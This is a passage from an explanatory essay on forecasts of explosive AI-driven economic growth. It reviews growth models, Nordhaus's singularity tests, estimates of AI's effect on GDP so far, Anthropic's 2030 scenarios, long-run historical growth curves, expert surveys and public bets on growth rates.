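One answer is that a market can shrink as a share of output while growing in absolute terms. If output rises tenfold and consumption falls from 80 to 40 percent of it, consumers still buy five times as much as before. Firms that buy machines are customers too. Trammell and Korinek's result that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent acceleration supports this answer, but it concerns households' willingness to save, so it doesn't guarantee that firms will build factories during a transition, while millions of their customers are losing their wages.

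**Cyber incidents.** A single incident would have to be enormous to reduce output for long. If an attack destroyed a tenth of output in an economy growing by 15 percent a year, growth would make up the loss in about nine months. Repeated damage is more serious, since losing 5 percent of output every year would cut 15 percent growth to about 9 percent. Those who expect explosive growth have to assume that defences improve about as fast as attacks, or that the damage doesn't grow with the economy. Fear of attacks could also make companies slower to hand work to AI, which would undermine the first assumption.

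The assumption of explosive technological progress is not strictly necessary, because automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Binder's industry tables imply growth of just under 10 percent a year at the current American rate of investment. If the United States invested 30 percent of its output, the same calculation would give roughly 17 percent, with no new inventions. But robots would then have to do all physical work, so the less AI research achieves, the more complete automation has to be.

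Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in requiring all five assumptions. Each can hold partly, and one that holds strongly can make up for others that don't. Their case for doubting double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years depends most on the speed of automation, since nearly every route to explosive growth requires machines to take over a large part of the economy in that time.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

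If machines were taking over that quickly, economic statistics should start to show it. Nordhaus proposed six signs of this, based on a model in which labour works alongside information capital such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above one, growth in the model rises without bound and the owners of information capital end up with nearly all income.

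The table gives the results from the 2017 draft, which used American data up to about 2015. In the final version, published in a journal, Nordhaus (2021) still concluded that the singularity was not near. The current readings come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows three of the six signs.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in the 2017 draft | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
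|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above one) | Ambiguous: σ is close to one | Not tracked, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it had slowed since the 1950s | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but a singularity is about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly | Not tracked, because the ratio could go either way |
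| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked yet |

For the sixth test, Nordhaus looked at industries that use information technology. If computers were improving faster than official figures showed, those industries would appear to produce more from the same inputs, but he found no broad increase of this kind.

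The "strong" readings are weaker evidence of an AI effect than they sound. Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with the values it would probably have taken if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and counts a reading in the top 5 percent as strong evidence. An indicator that kept rising as it had before 2010 can therefore score highly even if AI had no effect on it. The lab describes both of its strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, as continuations of historical trends.

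Of the tracker's 12 indicators, six are neutral and four give mild evidence. The indicator most relevant to the reinvestment argument measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100 percent if machines built machines without people, but it is flat or slightly falling.

The tracker rated long-term real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence in July. Higher rates could mean that people expect to be much richer and see less reason to save. The cause could also be more ordinary, as spending on data centres adds to demand and central banks raise rates to contain it.

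These tests would work well for a gradual transformation. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, and it passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. His estimate of a century assumes that this share keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year. A forecast of explosive growth implies that the rise will speed up, and the tests can show that this hasn't begun but not that it won't happen.

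### What AI has added to GDP so far

AI has so far affected American GDP mainly through spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend equalled 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

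Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imported equipment, which adds to the GDP of the countries that make it, not the United States. AI had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, including the effect of the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more. In *What If?*, Furman cautions that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and may understate such effects.

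The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI itself and from the new data centres, so it can't be used to predict what more capable AI would do. It does show that GDP figures can mislead in the short run. Growth could rise because companies are building data centres that turn out not to be needed, and it could fall when construction slows even as AI becomes more useful.

The forecasts are more directly about productivity, and Furman calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use it only lightly or not at all.

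The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees. Fortune (2026) reports that he attributes the productivity revival to AI and says a small group of companies already use agents to automate whole sequences of work, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. Five months later, the tracker from the lab he directs showed no break in productivity growth. Both accounts could be right, because a few very productive users barely affect a national average. If AI doubled productivity at firms that produce 1 percent of output, GDP would rise by about 1 percent, and that gain would be hard to separate from other causes of growth.

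Investment plans offer less direct evidence. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a study by Wachter and Wachter that estimates how much growth would justify AI companies' spending. In the moderate case, average growth would have to rise from 2 to 7 percent. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about market power and the chance of a boom. It also measures what companies are betting on, and the growth won't follow if they have overestimated demand.

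### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios for the American economy. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and stress that these are not predictions.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Yearly growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
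| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 15.4% |

The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it helps with each task and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income drops by a quarter, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

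Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) notes that the spread of broadband in the late 1990s added about a percentage point to American growth, taking it to around 5 percent. Growth in even the substantial scenario is therefore close to a rate the US has reached before. Its author, the economist Diane Coyle, objects that such studies focus on how much AI could help people produce and rarely cover what people would want to buy. The objection applies to these scenarios because the model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and lead to more job losses.

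The extreme scenario is surprising because growth reaches 15 percent without robots or a research explosion, and with σ at only 0.5. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still limit the gain. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. Two of them, Korinek and Jones, have worked on opposite sides of the debate over that feedback. Korinek helped build the model in which automating 13 percent of tasks makes growth explode, and Jones developed the weak-links forecasts.

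On these assumptions, very fast automation of office work would be enough to produce one or two years of double-digit growth. But that gain happens only once, and the scenarios end in 2030, too early to show whether growth would continue after AI has taken over most cognitive tasks. Sustaining that rate would require machines to take over physical work too, or technology to advance much faster.

Current data can't show which of the three scenarios is under way, because nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. In all three, the model produces small effects at this stage, like those that Furman and the Federal Reserve's economists found in 2026.

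## How much weight can growth forecasts put on these models?

Anyone forecasting growth in the 2030s has to rely on a model, because current data provide so little evidence. How far to trust the model is a separate question from whether growth will explode. Trammell, for example, expects automated research to bring a technological explosion but doubts the evidence usually given for when it will happen.

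### Steady growth is a model too

The models are useful partly because they identify the quantities people disagree about, which makes a forecast easier to test than a general claim that AI will transform the economy. If a forecast assumes that r is 1.2, others can try to measure r, and a value of 0.8 would count against the forecast. Naam's estimate of the feedback loop's strength is very different from that of Cunningham and colleagues, and the equations trace most of the difference to one number, how much improvements in AI add to research effort.

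The usual alternative is to assume that growth will continue as before. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, through electrification, the Depression and the spread of computers. That record deserves a lot of weight, but extending it also requires a model. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) points out that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan's model, the standard growth model of the 1950s, produces steady growth only because it assumes technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

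A companion essay, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives an example of what happens without that assumption. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy produces, so after one generation there are two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation adds those four units to each input, making six, and output rises to 36. Output has therefore grown fourfold and then ninefold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation.

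Roodman finds that explosive growth is the normal result under broadly plausible assumptions, and that it can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find. He knows of no equally simple explanation for two centuries of steady growth. Population growth is the best candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed.

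### Twelve thousand years of growth

Over a long enough period, growth has clearly sped up. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that better technology can feed more people. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which roughly matches Kremer's data until recently.

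| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Extending the pattern gives an infinite population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, apparently not quite seriously, predicted this for Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has fallen by about half since its peak in 1968.

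Roodman fitted a similar equation to the world's total output, whose growth has slowed less than population growth. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, which has the same role as ε in the toy equation. Random shocks push output above or below its path. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of world output has raised the growth rate by about 46 percent. The median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

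The main objection is that the early data are too poor to support any curve. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. If there was only one jump, forecasters have much less reason to expect another.

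One commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. But the commenter replied that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model made of separate jumps needs more parameters. Even without ancient censuses, we can tell that growth in income per person must have sped up at some point. If incomes had always grown by 2 percent a year, people in 1600 would have lived on less than one four-thousandth of today's income and starved. We can't tell from this calculation whether growth sped up smoothly.

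*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output as a series of exponential growth modes separated by jumps in the growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode is heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple curve that reaches infinity. If the next jump resembled earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. But there have been very few jumps, and the same method suggested that the next one should have come in 1976 or 1996.

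Roodman's model also predicts timing poorly. Fitted only to earlier data, it underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates growth since 1990. Without the random shocks, the equation implies growth of 6 to 7 percent in 2019, but world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date at which the model's output becomes infinite from 2031 to 2047.

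Even *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the idea of accelerating growth, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous. The long record is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2 percent, but it is a poor guide to the 2030s. In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. That loop ended when birth rates fell, and we can't tell from history whether AI will restore it.

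### Beyond the range of the data

Models of AI research extrapolate further from a shorter record. Epoch AI's data on image recognition cover about 13 doublings of efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling for software is 44 doublings away. Davidson and Houlden let r fall as software approaches that ceiling, but there are no data on how quickly it should fall.

A small error in such a parameter can also reverse the forecast. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is only 7 percent above the threshold for an explosion. Samuel Hammond makes the same criticism of whole-economy models in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a reply to Davidson's 2021 report and to Erdil and Besiroglu. In these models, if machines can do all work, output depends only on capital. Growth then eventually stops if the exponent on capital is slightly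 below one, but output becomes infinite if it is slightly above one.

We can test how much this matters with the earlier example of an economy that invests 20 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year.

| Exponent on capital | Output after 15 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.5 times | Stops growing at about 275 billion times its starting level |
| 1 | 8.1 times | Grows by 15 percent a year forever |
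| 1.05 | 10.4 times | Becomes infinite after about 115 years, if reinvestment is continuous |

Hammond is right about the last column, but in a forecast of the next 15 years the three cases are fairly similar, and all of them are explosive by the standards of economic history. Whether the exponent comes close to one matters far more, because with today's value of about one third the same economy would never more than double. Hammond's objection is stronger for software, where a doubling can take months and a small error in r makes a big difference within a few years.

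Hammond also thinks endogenous growth theory, in which the economy produces its own technology, is the wrong tool. A pizzeria that puts its revenue into better pizza-making may get more and more efficient, but eventually people want hamburgers, and not all of the ideas for making pizza apply to making those. Increasing returns in one firm therefore needn't mean increasing returns for the whole economy. If they did, he argues, countries with growing populations should get richer per person, and the evidence doesn't support that.

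Kremer had already answered the last point. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, including places with far more people, so comparing modern countries is a poor test. Among regions that had no contact with each other, those with larger populations did advance faster. The pizzeria example is a better objection, and it applies to AI as well, since better training methods don't automatically improve house-building. Davidson and colleagues try to address this with a model that has separate sectors, but its results depend on how strongly the sectors are linked.

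Hammond prefers a model by the economist Thomas Philippon in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Suppose productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 points a year, and AI raises the gain to 20 points. Growth jumps from 2 to 20 percent, then falls as productivity rises, to 10 percent after five years and below 7 percent after ten. Hammond therefore expects a speed-up that could be dramatic but temporary, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

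Philippon found that the yearly gain in the United States changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electrification. That makes a tenfold jump look unlikely. But the model Hammond uses doesn't explain where the yearly gain comes from, so, like Solow's, it can't predict what would happen if machines took over research.

### When the answer is infinity

Since nothing real becomes infinite, a model with a singularity must fail somewhere. Nordhaus reports that economists have long treated growth toward a singularity as a curiosity. Most saw it as a reason to look for a better model, because the models that produced it left out diminishing returns to research and actual productivity growth was not accelerating.

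An infinite result is not enough reason to dismiss a forecast, because it shows that the equation stops working before a certain date but not how long before. Steady growth of 2 percent a year would multiply output by 10^86 in 10,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet nobody rejects a forecast of 2 percent for next year on those grounds.

Roodman names three things his model leaves out that would matter as growth sped up: innovations take time to spread, people would change how much they save and what they invest in, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He doesn't consider that realistic, but it shows that explosive growth need not end in a comfortable plateau. Roodman takes the infinities his model predicts as a sign that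 the human economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

### Making a usable forecast from a singularity

A forecaster can still use a model that predicts infinite output by estimating when growth will reach a finite threshold. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson interprets Roodman's result as a 50 percent chance that growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043. Statisticians can measure whether growth has reached that rate, and the equation may still hold at that point.

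Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and a model predicts infinite output in 15 years. The table shows what happens if growth follows the model until it reaches a maximum rate, then stays at that rate. The rates are continuous, and two of them come from Binder's industry tables.

| Fastest growth the forecaster allows | Output after 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Infinite | No answer |
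| 0.56 a year (everything reinvested, existing production methods) | 5.9 times | 96 times |
| 0.30 a year | 4.4 times | 20 times |
| 0.10 a year (about the rate at current American investment) | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |

By year 20, the limit matters more than the date of the singularity. The forecaster also needs a limit on the level of output. Sunlight delivers at least 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people now use. On the table's 0.56 path, the economy would reach 5,000 times its starting size after about 27 years. At today's energy use per unit of output, it would then need 5,000 times as much energy, so people would have to use energy much more efficiently or start collecting it elsewhere.

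A range of possible limits implies a range of growth rates, but people in the AI industry often give a single number. Moll and Imas quote forecasts of 10 to 15 percent annual growth from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 30 percent or more from Aschenbrenner, and "economic doublings" in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. They interpret the last as growth of 100 percent a year. These forecasts are not much use for planning without probabilities.

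A forecast is clearer if it separates the possible regimes and gives each its own probability. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas separated them, without probabilities, in a chart that Moneywise describes. The chart shows four paths to 2050: trend growth of 1.9 percent, growth of 2.1 percent with a modest boost from AI, an "upside singularity" and a "downside singularity". A forecast might look like this, with invented probabilities and the downside singularity left out.

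| Regime | Yearly growth | Probability | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2% | 75% | 1.8 times |
| Large boost from AI | 5% | 20% | 4.3 times |
| Explosive growth | 15% | 5% | 66 times |

Average output after 30 years is 5.5 times today's, and the regime with a 5 percent probability accounts for 60 percent of that average. The average corresponds to growth of 5.9 percent a year, a rate that does not occur in any of the regimes. Someone planning a pension system should look at the whole table, since the most likely result is less than a third of the average.

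A simulation can't supply these probabilities directly, because its results depend on the assumption that its equations are right. Tadepalli's 49 percent, for example, is a share of parameter draws. A forecaster who gives that model a 50 percent chance of being right, and would otherwise put the chance of a software explosion at 10 percent, should put the overall chance at about 30 percent. The 50 percent and the 10 percent are both judgments that better data on r would not settle.

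### Surveys, scenarios and bets

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold. This meant that effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

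When told to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts said 20.5 percent and the superforecasters 18 percent. They disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are fragile.

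Recent data suggest that 8 percent was too low. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, and METR's later estimate for models from all developers is a further speed-up of 1.4 times since October 2025. Together, these make the pace roughly 2.7 times what it was before April 2024. If index points are a fair measure of effective compute, progress is already close to the threshold of three times the old pace, but it would have to average that throughout 2027 and 2028.

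In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of a model training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. That is much higher than either median, but his estimate is not about speed. Clark works at Anthropic and can see internal evidence that the survey's participants could not, though he also has a stake in the company.

*AI 2027* has done well so far on the speed of progress. Mowshowitz considers the doubling that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion, under the heading "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027". They use different measures. One method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* for dating the superhuman coder extrapolates METR's time horizon and also requires AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as people. Naam looks at the much shorter research tasks that AI completes inside companies. Whether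 the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, will be a better test than anything so far.

Accuracy on near-term questions may be little guide to accuracy over the long run. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasts of GDP based on technology have a worse record. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Ray Kurzweil argued around the turn of the century that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that its growth would accelerate. Since 2002, it has mostly grown by less than 3.5 percent a year.

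Some economists and AI researchers have bet on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that Moll and four others agreed to in August. Moll's side wins if American real GDP per person stays less than 15 percent above its previous peak, measured a year earlier, in every quarter through the end of 2033. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

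Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho has staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these four-to-one odds, the side betting on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bets therefore show only that this side thinks the chance is above 20 percent and the other side thinks it is below. The fast-growth side may be more confident than the odds suggest, because the $100,000 that Albanie and Cohen would each win would be worth less to them if a boom had already made them much richer.

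The threshold is high enough that even Anthropic's extreme scenario might not reach it. In that scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2030, or about 14.8 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent. The deadline is also early enough that Moll would win the bet if growth took off in 2035, even though the models that predict an explosion would have been broadly right.

An older bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, allows more time and also counts energy use. Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth by 2043, made the bet with Ted Sanders, who doubts it. Barnett wins if, before 2043, either world output or world primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. He could therefore still win on energy use if industry grew explosively but statisticians could no longer agree on how to measure GDP.
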